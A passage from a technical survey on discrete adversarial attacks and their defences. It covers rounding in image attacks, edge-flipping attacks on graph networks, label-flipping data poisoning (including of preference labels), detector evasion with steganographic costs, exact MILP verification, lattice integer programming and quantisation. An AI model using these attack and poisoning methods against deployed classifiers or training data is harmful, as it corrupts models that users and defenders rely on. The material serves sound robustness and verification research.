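The choice of costs wᵢ can also make an attack harder to detect. Bonnet and colleagues borrowed costs from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images, which assigns low costs to changes in noisy areas and high costs to changes in smooth areas. A detector caught 93.3% of the attacked images when the attack used ordinary distances, but only 44.2% when it used the best steganographic costs. The attack's success rate against the classifier stayed at 88%, though the changes doubled in length from 84 to 168.

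### Rounding during the attack

Rounding once at the end leaves the attacker no chance to correct the damage. Zhang and colleagues compared this with rounding after every step, so that later steps can compensate. All versions of their attack fooled the model on every photograph, but the lengths differed greatly (converted here to grey levels):

| When the attack rounds | Average length after 20 steps | After 100 steps |
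|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 367 | 365 |
| After every step | 105 | 82 |
| After every step, with adjusted step lengths | 89 | 71 |

The adjustment matters because rounding can erase a short step. The attacks in *Dithering Defense* (2026) take 50 steps with a step size of 0.24 grey levels. If an attacker moved each pixel by that amount and then rounded the image, the result would be the original image every time.

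That paper studies a defence that reduces incoming images to a few brightness levels. To test it against an attacker who knows about it, the experimenters also quantise the image inside the attack, to between 3 and 15 levels. They do this either before every step or before a random half of the steps, and report the most damaging of the ten combinations.

Gradient descent has trouble with rounding because the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, which gives no direction in which to move. The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the rounded value to compute the loss but treating rounding as if it had slope 1 when computing the gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this estimator to alter photographs so that people cannot easily train a deepfake generator on them. The alterations have to survive JPEG compression, which rounds the image data, because social media platforms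 compress uploaded pictures.

The estimator gives the slope of a different function, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best integer. Suppose the loss is (round(x) − 0.4)², which is smallest when x rounds to 0. At x = 0.3, the estimated slope is −0.8, so the search increases x until it rounds to 1. The slope then becomes 1.2, and the search decreases x again. Because x keeps crossing 0.5 and never settles, the attacker has to record the best integer point found along the way.

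### Searching whole numbers directly

Bu and colleagues avoid rounding. Their attack needs only the probabilities that the model gives to each label, not its gradient. It draws random whole-number changes within a fixed limit, tests them, and separates the few most promising from the rest. It then picks one of the promising changes and, for some randomly chosen pixels, narrows the range of values to exclude many of the less promising changes. It draws new samples from the narrowed ranges and repeats the process. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a flamingo as a "hook" after 388 rounds.

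This search succeeded nearly 100% of the time on digits and photographs, about as often as attacks that use gradients. It also succeeded every time against the defence that had won a 2017 competition. It is not guaranteed to succeed on a new model, but when it does, the result is a valid image.

Some attackers see only the final label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes *RayS*, an attack for this setting that searches over lists of −1 and +1, with one sign for each pixel value. It flips large blocks of signs first and then smaller ones. RayS relies on the observation that when the limit applies to the largest single change, good attacks often move every pixel value up or down by the full amount. If that amount is a whole number of grey levels, the result is already a valid image and needs no rounding.

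### Yes-or-no choices: attacks on graphs

Rounding a pixel value to the nearest whole number changes it by at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. A yes-or-no choice can only be 0 or 1, so a value of 0.5 is as far as possible from either valid answer.

The standard examples are attacks on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using its edges. The nodes might be scientific papers, with an edge between two papers if one cites the other. An attacker adds or removes edges to make the model misclassify nodes. A graph with N nodes has n = N(N − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, so 2,000 nodes give about two million possible edge changes.

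Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, set sᵢ = 1 if the attacker flips pair i, meaning adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. With a budget of K flips, the attacker has to

minimise f(s) subject to s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ K, with every sᵢ equal to 0 or 1,

where f is low when the model misclassifies many nodes. They use the usual relaxation to values from 0 to 1, which *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes as common practice for attacks with a fixed budget.

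Xu and colleagues solve the relaxed problem with projected gradient descent. Each iteration moves s a short distance against the gradient of f, then replaces the result a with the nearest point that meets the constraints. If the entries of a add up to at most K after being clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the clipped vector is that nearest point. Otherwise, the method finds a μ for which the entries aᵢ − μ, once clipped, add up to exactly K. For a = (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and K = 1, μ is about 0.27 and the result is about (0.63, 0.33, 0.03).

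The final step is random rounding, in which the attacker flips each pair i with probability sᵢ. The attacker makes 20 such draws and keeps the one with the lowest loss among those that stay within the budget. If the entries of s add up to K, the draws contain K flips on average, so up to about half of them can exceed the budget, but all 20 will very rarely do so.

With a budget of 5% of the existing edges, the attack raised the error rate on the citation dataset Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack with the same budget raised it to 25.2%. On a second dataset, Citeseer, the attack raised the error rate from 28.9% to 37.1% with the better of two loss functions, and the greedy attack raised it to 34.6%. Choosing all the edges together therefore worked better than choosing them one at a time. A version designed for a defender who retrains the model had no clear advantage over the best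 earlier attack.

A graph with a million nodes has about 500 billion pairs of nodes, so attacks on very large graphs need another shortcut. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that computes the gradient for only a random sample of the pairs at a time.

### What random rounding costs

A relaxed solution can be useless if f is an arbitrary function. Suppose the effect of an attack on one edge is 4s(1 − s), where s = 1 means the edge is flipped and s = 0 means it is left alone. The effect is 1 at s = ½ but 0 at both s = 0 and s = 1, so the relaxed attack seems to work perfectly even though no real attack has any effect.

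When effects add up, as in label flipping, one can calculate the cost exactly. Let x be a random rounding of s, with V and t the effect matrix and target as before. Each xᵢ has mean sᵢ and variance sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), and the choices are independent, so the average squared residual is

‖Vs − t‖² + Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)·‖vᵢ‖².

The second term is the error added by rounding. It is zero if every entry of s is already 0 or 1, and largest if every entry is ½.

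In the earlier example, three label flips raise a total by 3, 2 and 1, and the target is 4. The shortest real solution is (0.86, 0.57, 0.29), which ordinary rounding turns into (1, 1, 0), for a total of 5. Random rounding has a higher average squared residual, 2.3 compared with 1, but each draw has about a 10% chance of producing the exact attack, (1, 0, 1), so 20 draws have an 89% chance of including it. With hundreds of fractional entries, the chance of drawing any particular set of flips becomes negligible.

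Before rounding, the attacker can reduce the number of fractional entries. If V has d rows and s has more than d fractional entries, the columns for those entries are linearly dependent, so the attacker can adjust the entries without changing Vs until one of them reaches 0 or 1. Repeating this leaves at most d fractional entries. Since sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is at most ¼ for each entry, random rounding adds at most dB²/4 to the average squared residual, where B is the length of the longest column. At least one rounding must do as well as the average, so whenever a fractional attack reaches the target exactly, some integer attack comes within ½B√d of it.

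With 384 features, this distance is 9.8 times the length of the longest column, whether there are 1,000 labels or 160,000. The guarantee for LLL with nearest plane gets exponentially worse as the number of labels grows. An error of ten column lengths may be unimportant in an attack that needs 48,000 flips, but it is larger than the whole of an attack that needs seven. Rounding can also change the number of flips, though an attacker can control this by adding a row of ones to V, which makes the number of flips one more total to preserve.

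Effects that do not add up allow a weaker guarantee. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker gives each training example a whole-number weight, so that 0 removes the example and 2 counts it twice. The attack solves the problem for real weights w and then moves to the nearest permitted whole-number weights ŵ. If the gradient of the attacker's loss F changes by at most ξ per unit of distance, then

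F(ŵ) − F(w) ≤ ∇F(w)·(ŵ − w) + (ξ/2)·‖ŵ − w‖².

The loss can't rise much if the real weights were already close to whole numbers. Ordinary rounding moves each of the n weights by at most ½, so the last term is at most ξn/8. The bound compares ŵ only with the point that gradient descent reached, so rounding well doesn't help if that point was poor. For convex losses, the paper also gives a bound relative to the best integer attack.

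### Choices among several options

Some choices have more than two options, such as a rating of one to five stars that an attacker plants in the training data of a recommendation system. The attacker can give each option k a probability pₖ and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent. But a randomly drawn option changes in jumps as the probabilities change, so the attacker cannot backpropagate through the draw.

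The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the jump with a smooth approximation. It draws a random number gₖ = −log(−log Uₖ) for each option, where Uₖ is uniform between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the largest value of log pₖ + gₖ selects each option with exactly the right probability pₖ. The method then softens this choice into the weights

yₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where τ > 0 is called the temperature. The weights add up to 1, and the gradient can pass through them because the randomness is all in the gₖ.

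Suppose three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. The second option wins because it has the largest sum. At τ = 1, the weights are 0.38, 0.51 and 0.10, a mixture that no real attack can use. At τ = 0.1, they are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00, which is close to choosing the second option outright. A low temperature reduces the loss from rounding, but it also makes the gradients erratic, because a small change in the probabilities can shift most of the weight from one option to another. Attackers usually start with a high temperature and lower it gradually.

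At the end, the attacker either samples each discrete choice from the final probabilities or takes the most likely option. There is no general guarantee that any of the samples is close to the best attack. A language model's tokens form a finite codebook, so there too a weighted mixture of tokens usually doesn't correspond to any valid token.

### A cube and a sphere

Another approach builds the yes-or-no requirement into the continuous problem. The points of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ have coordinates between 0 and 1, so each (xᵢ − ½)² is at most ¼, and it equals ¼ only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. Adding these up shows that

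{0, 1}ⁿ = [0, 1]ⁿ ∩ {x : ‖x − ½‖² = n/4}.

The sphere around the centre of the cube touches the cube only at its corners, so requiring a point to lie on both shapes is equivalent to the original constraint. The problem is therefore as hard as before, but each shape is easy to handle separately.

Wu and Ghanem (2016), in *ℓp-Box ADMM*, combine them using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into parts and gradually forces the parts to agree. They keep three versions of the solution: x, which makes the objective small, z₁, which stays in the cube, and z₂, which stays on the sphere. Each iteration has three steps:

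1. Choose x to minimise the objective plus a penalty for its distance from z₁ and z₂. For a squared residual, this means solving a system of linear equations.
2. Move z₁ to the point of the cube nearest to x, and z₂ to the point of the sphere nearest to x, after small corrections for past disagreement.
3. Update the corrections in proportion to the differences x − z₁ and x − z₂.

Clipping each coordinate to between 0 and 1 gives the nearest point of the cube. To find the nearest point of the sphere, one stretches or shrinks the line from the centre to x until its length is √n/2. For example, x = (0.86, 0.57, 0.29) is already in the cube, and the nearest point of the sphere is about (1.23, 0.65, 0.06). The sphere pushes the coordinates away from ½, and the cube stops them from going past 0 or 1. When all three versions agree, every coordinate of the solution is 0 or 1, so no rounding is needed.

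For quadratic objectives, Wu and Ghanem prove that the method converges to a 0/1 solution that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. The proof assumes that the corrections stay bounded and settle. Wu and Ghanem can't guarantee this in general, but it held in all their experiments. *Improved semidefinite programming bounds for the maximum k-colorable subgraph problem* (2026) adapts the method to colouring graphs and warns that the sphere's non-convexity affects convergence.

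Even when the method converges, the theorem guarantees only that the answer is a valid attack, not that it is a good one. Let g be the gradient of the objective at some 0/1 point. The KKT conditions require a number v for which −gᵢ − v is nonnegative wherever xᵢ = 1 and gᵢ − v is nonnegative wherever xᵢ = 0. Any sufficiently negative v meets all these requirements. So every 0/1 point that satisfies the problem's other constraints, even the worst one, also satisfies the KKT conditions.

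The evidence that this method finds good solutions is experimental. Wu and Ghanem used it to divide an image of 500,000 pixels into foreground and background, a problem for which a specialised algorithm finds the true optimum. Their result was within 0.5% of the optimum and took 29 seconds, while relaxing to the cube alone gave a result 3.6% from the optimum and took 127 seconds. However, this problem has a helpful structure that an attacker's problem may lack.

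### Why attackers prefer relaxations to lattices

A lattice algorithm needs a fixed effect matrix, whereas gradient descent recomputes the effects after every step. Recomputing them is a large advantage against neural networks, where each change alters the effects of the others. Gradient descent is also fast, taking between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds for 100 steps on a photograph with 268,203 values in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

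Many of these problems are too large for the lattice attack. For a graph with 2,000 nodes, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack would have to reduce a basis of about two million vectors. The ADMM method can work with the effect matrix directly, because solving its linear equations requires only repeated multiplication by V and its transpose.

A relaxation also makes it easy to enforce limits on each unknown. The attacker keeps the original basis and can clip each coordinate to its range, whereas basis reduction changes the coordinates and turns the same limits into a skewed region.

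These advantages matter less when the attacker must hit a target very precisely. Any image on the wrong side of the boundary fools an image classifier, so many roundings may work. But when an attacker can flip 50 labels and must match ten totals almost exactly, rounding could miss the target by more than the length of a column. A lattice method looks for combinations whose errors cancel, so it is more likely to be worth the computation in this case.

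## Exact integer programming and the bounds that relaxations give

Exact integer programming can find an attack and prove that no smaller one exists, whereas rounding, greedy selection and the nearest plane algorithm can only find attacks. It also works for neural networks, where effects aren't additive, because a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can describe the whole network instead of an effect matrix. A solver that runs out of time still gives a proven lower bound on the size of any attack.

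### From a network to inequalities

Each unit of a network computes a sum s of its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies a simple function to s. Linear constraints can describe the sum directly but not the function, because it bends or jumps.

A ReLU outputs y = max(0, s). Suppose that s always lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes such a unit exactly with one binary unknown h and four inequalities:

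y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·h and y ≤ s − ℓ·(1 − h).

The constraints force y = s when h = 1 (the unit is on) and y = 0 when h = 0 (the unit is off). A unit whose sum has the same sign for all permitted inputs is always on or always off, so it needs no binary unknown. The smaller the changes the attacker may make, the fewer binary unknowns the program needs.

This is called the big-M formulation, and its M is unrelated to the penalty weight M of the lattice attack. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) describes it as the main way to encode a trained network. Older encodings listed "on" and "off" as separate cases for every unit, which created too many branches. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents the MILP as a remedy for this.

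In a binarised network, every weight is −1 or +1, and each hidden unit outputs +1 if s ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, encode this sign unit with two inequalities,

s ≤ u·h and s ≥ ℓ·(1 − h),

and the output 2h − 1. If h = 1, s must lie between 0 and u, and if h = 0, between ℓ and 0. When s is exactly 0, the inequalities allow either output although the real unit gives +1, so an attacker should run the solver's answer on the real network.

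### A one-neuron attack

Take a network with a single ReLU,

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5),

where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels, from 0 to 1. Both are now 0.5, so y = 0. The label changes if y reaches 0.4. The attacker wants the smallest ε for which changing each pixel by at most ε is enough.

The sum lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the upper limits on y are

y ≤ 0.5h and y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5h.

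The linear relaxation lets h take any value from 0 to 1. For y to reach 0.4, h must be at least 0.8, which requires x₁ + x₂ to be at least 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. The relaxed optimum is therefore x₁ = x₂ = 0.8 with ε = 0.3. The real neuron outputs only 0.1 at this point, so it isn't an attack. But every real attack satisfies the relaxed constraints, so none can have ε below 0.3.

The solver now branches on h. With h = 0, y can't exceed 0, so no attack exists. With h = 1, the attacker needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.9, so the exact minimum is ε = 0.45.

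If brightness can change only in steps of 0.1, the attacker can write x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1z₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1z₂ and require z₁ and z₂ to be integers. The best attack is then (1.0, 0.9), with ε = 0.5. The solver handles the integer requirement directly, so the attacker doesn't need to round afterwards.

### Branch and bound

For a larger network, the solver repeats the same steps:

1. Solve the linear relaxation. If all the binary unknowns come out as 0 or 1, the result is a real attack.
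2. Otherwise, pick a fractional unknown and create two branches, one where it is 0 and one where it is 1.
3. Solve the relaxation of each branch. Discard a branch if it has no solution, or if its lower bound is no better than the best attack found so far.
4. Continue until no branches remain.

With k binary unknowns there can be 2ᵏ branches, so the method depends on discarding most of them early. The lowest bound among the open branches is a lower bound for the whole problem. If the best attack found so far has ε = 0.45 and the lowest open bound is 0.40, the minimum is between 0.40 and 0.45, and a defender can already rely on 0.40.

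Defenders often fix ε and ask only whether an attack exists. The solver then maximises the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. If the relaxation's maximum is negative for every wrong label, the network is robust at that input. The conditions that rule out attacks with at most K label flips work on the same principle, but they use a single formula instead of a search.

Tight limits ℓ and u save a lot of branching. In the one-neuron example, an attacker with ε = 0.4 can reach only brightnesses from 0.1 to 0.9, so y is at most 0.3, which proves without branching that no attack exists. In deeper networks the limits get looser, because simple methods compute them separately for each unit. If two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the separate limits allow anything from −1 to 1.

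The big-M relaxation is also loose for a single neuron. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) uses the neuron above as an example. At the input (1, 0) its true output is 0, but the relaxation allows up to 0.25. The relaxation depends only on the sum of the inputs, so it gives the same bound at (1, 0) as at (0.5, 0.5). Any convex relaxation must allow 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), because that point is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. The tightest convex relaxation depends on the individual inputs rather than just their sum, and allows only 0 at (1, 0). Tighter formulations make each linear program larger, and the partition-based ones offer a range of compromises between tightness and size.

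### Attacks on binarised networks

The sign function, like rounding, has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient attacks on binarised networks need a smooth substitute. Khalil and colleagues show that this substitute can be misleading. When they varied a single input to a small network, the outputs computed with the substitute differed greatly from the real ones.

The attacked networks had either two to five hidden layers of 100 units or two hidden layers of up to 500 units. They classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and the experiments used 100 test images from each dataset. The attack had to make the network output the label it ranked second for the original image, while changing each pixel by at most ε.

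The exact MILP worked only for the smallest cases. With ε = 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds for two layers of 100 units and 777 seconds for two layers of 200. For larger ε, most runs hit the time limit. Khalil and colleagues mainly blame the weak linear relaxation. For example, if a sign unit replaces the ReLU in the one-neuron example, the true output at (0.5, 0.5) is −1, but the relaxation allows any value up to ⅓ at the same input.

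Their faster method, IProp, works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the last hidden layer has three units, with weights (1, −1, 1) to the attacker's label and (−1, 1, 1) to the current one. The difference is (2, −2, 0), so the attacker wants the first unit at +1 and the second at −1, and the third doesn't matter. IProp then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the units that already have the desired value, and add a small random sample of the others as targets.
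2. Solve a small MILP to find outputs of the previous layer that achieve as many targets as possible. Among equally good answers, prefer the one closest to the layer's present outputs.
3. Repeat this down to the first hidden layer, then look for pixel changes within ε that produce the outputs it needs.
4. Run the changed image through the real network, and keep the change if it improves the attack.

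The small sample matters because a tight limit on the pixels makes ambitious targets unreachable. The sample starts at 5% of the layer's width and halves after five rounds without progress. Each small MILP is still NP-hard, but the solver usually finished it within seconds.

IProp came close to the exact MILP on small networks and succeeded more often than an iterated fast gradient sign attack on nearly all the networks. The gradient attack improved little after the first 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger attacks. Starting IProp from the result of five seconds of gradient search could improve it considerably.

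The comparison covers only one gradient attack, and the paper gives the time limit as three minutes in one place and 1,800 seconds for the MILP in another. The pixel changes were also continuous. At ε = 0.005, the smallest limit the paper discusses, a pixel can change by at most 1.3 grey levels, so a valid image allows only changes of −1, 0 or 1. Some of these attacks might fail once the pixel values are rounded to whole grey levels.

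### How close heuristic attacks come

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the changes found by heuristic attacks with the smallest possible ones, on small networks that classified digits and small colour photographs. They ran seven attacks on each input and kept the smallest successful change, which was on average only 2.04% to 4.65% larger than the true minimum.

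So heuristics can be nearly optimal on small networks, whereas the gradient attack on binarised networks often fell well short of the optimum. Much of this difference is probably due to the type of network, since ReLUs have useful gradients and sign units don't. A pool of seven attacks is also more likely to succeed than a single attack. But a heuristic can only overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so an average error of a few per cent doesn't guarantee that any particular image is safe. We can also infer little from it about networks too large for an exact solver.

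Marro and Lombardi also prove that deciding whether an attack of a given size exists on a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, and that proving none exists is coNP-complete. The theorem covers inputs stored with a fixed number of bits, such as ordinary images. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. For example, the unit max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is false and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. The sum of these units, one per clause, is the number of false clauses.

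Finding weights that make a network robust, even at a single input, is harder still. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that would be in NP if every NP problem took only one step to solve. The defender has to find weights that withstand every attack, while the attacker needs only one attack that works against the given weights. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers so often defeat new defences.

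The asymmetry reverses if the defender runs an exact attack on each input it receives to check how close that input is to a different label. Running this defence is NP-hard, and defeating it with a change larger than the defender's limit is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. These are worst-case results, as are the hardness results for the closest vector problem.

### Exact verification in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how well tools can prove networks robust or find attacks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. The 2026 ranking, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up,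 Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, solved 92%.

The results varied greatly with the type of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Attacks found by the winner | Proofs by the winner | Unsolved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 33 | 127 | 40 |
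| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 0 | 123 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| Logical formulas written as ReLU networks | 100–35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because difficulty also depends on how many units the permitted change to the input can switch on or off. Four tools solved all the logical formulas, which had up to 100 variables, even though this kind of problem is NP-hard in general. For the binarised networks, no tool proved any case robust, but the winner found 36 attacks, which shows how much solvers have improved since 2018. Clautiaux and Ljubić (2025), in *Last fifty years of integer linear programming*, report similar progress for MILPs in general, with solvers now taking seconds on problems they could not solve a decade ago.

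The best tools now use linear bound propagation for most networks instead of a general MILP solver. This method replaces each uncertain ReLU with straight lines above and below it, then combines the lines layer by layer to bound the output. In the one-neuron example, the upper line is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/4, which gives the same bound of ε ≥ 0.3 as the linear program. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. It then branches on uncertain units, as a MILP solver does. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics cards do quickly. α,β-CROWN uses a full MILP only for smaller networks.

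SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool in the competition, runs a standard gradient attack and then tries to prove robustness by bound propagation without branching. It found 1,007 attacks and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 attacks and 1,982 proofs. Searching through branches therefore helps defenders more than attackers, at least on these networks.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition's winner gave one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, many more than the winner. But the test's creators had removed nearly all cases with known attacks, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

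Networks that round their values to more than two levels need a different encoding. If a unit rounds s to the nearest integer y, the constraints are y − ½ ≤ s ≤ y + ½, with y an integer. The relaxation drops the integer requirement, so y can be any number within ½ of s, and these errors can build up from layer to layer. A proof for the original network does not cover the rounded one. For instance, if the output y in the one-neuron example is rounded to the nearest 0.1, it only has to reach 0.35 to change the label, and the smallest attack falls from ε = 0.45 to 0.425.

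### When branching on single unknowns fails

A MILP can also represent label flipping. The attacker minimises e subject to

−e ≤ (Vz − t)ⱼ ≤ e for every coordinate j, with every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Exact integer programming minimises the largest entry of the residual and enforces the 0/1 limits exactly. But if there are many more labels than features, fractional flips can often reach the target exactly. The relaxation then gives a lower bound of 0, and the solver can discard almost no branches until it has fixed many labels.

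Suppose each of 51 labels raises a total by 2 when set to 1, and the attacker wants to raise it by exactly 51. This is impossible because the total can only rise by an even number. The relaxation still has a solution as long as the solver has set at most 25 labels to 1 and at most 25 to 0. The solver therefore can't discard any branch before it has fixed 26 labels, so it must examine at least 2²⁶ (about 67 million) branches.

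Branching on the number of flips, w = z₁ + … + z₅₁, settles the question immediately, because the equation requires w = 25.5, which rules out both w ≤ 25 and w ≥ 26. Preprocessing in real solvers catches an example this simple, but the same difficulty can appear in less obvious forms. The solver then needs a good combination of unknowns to branch on, which lattice methods can find.

### Lenstra's algorithm and its successors

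In 1983 Hendrik Lenstra proved that integer programming takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of unknowns n. To decide whether a convex region contains an integer point, his algorithm does the following:

1. Stretch the space until the region is roughly round. The integer points become a skewed lattice.
2. Reduce the lattice's basis with LLL.
3. Round the region's centre to a nearby lattice point. If the point lies inside the region, stop.
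4. Otherwise the region is thin compared with the lattice. Only a limited number of parallel hyperplanes of lattice points can cross it, so search each one, with one unknown fewer.

This resembles enumeration for the closest vector problem, except that a convex region replaces the ball around a target. The number of hyperplanes depends on n but not on the size of the numbers in the problem, so the running time is polynomial for fixed n.

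The algorithm relies on the fact that a convex region with no lattice point inside must be thin in some direction. Its width in its thinnest direction is at most a number called the flatness constant, which depends only on n. In the 51-label example, the region has width 0 in the direction (1, …, 1), because every relaxed solution has the same sum. Letwin, Reis and Rothvoss (2026), in *Strongly log-concave measures and lattices*, proved that the flatness constant grows no faster than n·√(log n). The best known lower bound is about 2n.

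Kannan later improved the dependence on n to n^(O(n)). Reis and Rothvoss (2023), in *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming*, reduced it to (log 2n)^(O(n)) with a randomised algorithm. Their proof uses the region's thinness in several dimensions at once instead of one. Reis told the University of Washington's Allen School (2024) that it was still unknown whether 2^(O(n)) was possible. Rothvoss said their result was unlikely to speed up solving practical problems, though it might inspire new heuristics.

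For label flipping, exhaustive search is still faster. With n = 50 and the constant in the exponent set to 1, (log 2n)ⁿ is about 10³³, while there are only about 10¹⁵ possible sets of flips. These algorithms are designed for unknowns with large ranges.

Another line of work suits attackers better, because it allows any number of unknowns but only a few equations. Suppose the attacker has to match d totals exactly, and each change moves each total by a whole number no larger than N. The best earlier algorithm took time N^(O(d²)). *Bounded Integer Programming in Almost N²ᵈ Time* (Chen, Mao and Zhang, 2026) reduced this to about N^(2d), plus the time to solve one linear program and a term linear in the number of unknowns. *Even Faster Algorithms for Bounded Integer Programming* (2026) lowers the exponent to between 1.5d and 2d. With one total and N = 1,000, N^(2d) is a million, which is easy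 even for 160,000 labels. With six totals it is 10³⁶, which is infeasible, and the datasets in the label-flipping experiments have hundreds of features.

### Changing the unknowns before branching

Lattice methods can also prepare a problem for ordinary branch and bound. If the attack must satisfy equations with integer coefficients, any two integer solutions differ by a vector in the kernel lattice, so the solver can branch on that vector's coefficients in a lattice basis.

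Suppose two changes raise a total by 301 and 503. The attacker can make each one any number of times but can't undo it, and wants to raise the total by exactly 150,599. Ordinary branch and bound works its way along the line of fractional solutions and needs hundreds of branches to discover that no attack exists. But every integer solution has the form

(−1, 300) + λ·(503, −301),

where λ is an integer. Neither count can be negative, so λ must lie between 0.002 and 0.997. No integer does, and the search ends immediately.

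When there are more unknowns, the solver first reduces the kernel basis with LLL so that it can branch along short, nearly perpendicular vectors. The skewed limits cause trouble for Babai's methods, but a linear program handles them as easily as any others.

Solvers for attacks on neural networks still branch on single units. Fixing a unit as on or off makes it linear and tightens the limits on later layers. Fixing a combination of units may not do this, because knowing that exactly one of two units is on doesn't determine which. The constraints are mostly inequalities with real coefficients, so there may be no integer equation to exploit. Networks also have thousands of units, and a new basis would mix unknowns from different layers and destroy the structure that makes bound propagation fast.

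These reformulations are more promising for exact label flipping with a few dozen labels, if the effects are whole numbers or the attacker rounds them to a fixed number of decimals. A MILP solver that branches in a reduced basis would be a stronger competitor to the lattice attack than greedy selection is, because it also uses the lattice but always stays within the 0/1 limits.

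## Integer weights: quantisation as nearest-plane rounding, and attacks on it

Developers already use the nearest plane algorithm, under another name and without basis reduction, to compress language models. Each layer of these models has thousands of integer unknowns, far more than a problem with a few dozen labels. Their experience is the best evidence of how the algorithm performs at scale with bounded integers.

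### Choosing integer weights

Each neuron in a linear layer has a list w of weights, one per input, and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. To quantise the neuron, a developer replaces w with a list v of integers and stores a step size that converts them back. Let the step size be 1 for simplicity.

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest integer. But the developer cares about the neuron's outputs more than its weights, so better methods use sample inputs, called calibration data. Let each row of a matrix X be one sample input to the layer. Then Xw lists the neuron's original outputs and Xv its outputs after quantisation, and the developer wants to

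minimise ‖Xw − Xv‖ over all vectors v of whole numbers.

This is a closest vector problem in which the columns of X are the basis and Xw is the target. Each neuron in the layer has its own target, but they all share the same basis.

A 4-bit weight must lie between −8 and 7, so the problem has a box constraint. The columns of X can also be linearly dependent, for example when there are fewer sample inputs than weights. *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (Birnick, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to stack μ times the identity matrix under X. Quantisation then extends the target with μw, which favours integers close to the original weights, and for very large μ the best answer is plain rounding. The lattice attack on preference labels extends its effect matrix in the same way, but it extends the target with zeros, which favours flipping no labels.

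### GPTQ on two weights

GPTQ, a standard method for compressing language models, quantises one weight at a time:

1. Round the weight to the nearest permitted integer.
2. Adjust the remaining weights, which are still real numbers, to cancel as much of the output error as possible.
3. Move on to the next weight.

Suppose a neuron has the weights (6.4, 0.2) and the sample inputs are (5, 7) and (2, 3). The columns of X are then (5, 2) and (7, 3), the bad basis from earlier sections, and the neuron's outputs are 33.4 and 13.4. Plain rounding gives the weights (6, 0) and the outputs 30 and 12, an error of 3.68.

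If GPTQ starts with the second weight, it rounds 0.2 to 0, which lowers the outputs by 1.4 and 0.6. The best correction raises the first weight by 0.2 × 41/29, or 0.28, where 41 is the dot product of the two columns and 29 is the squared length of the first. This makes the first weight 6.68, which rounds to 7. The result is (7, 0), with outputs 35 and 14 and an error of 1.71.

The nearest plane algorithm rounds the same two numbers. For the target (33.4, 13.4), the quotient for the second basis vector is 0.2, which rounds to 0, so the algorithm subtracts nothing. The quotient for the first is 193.8/29, or about 6.68, which rounds to 7.

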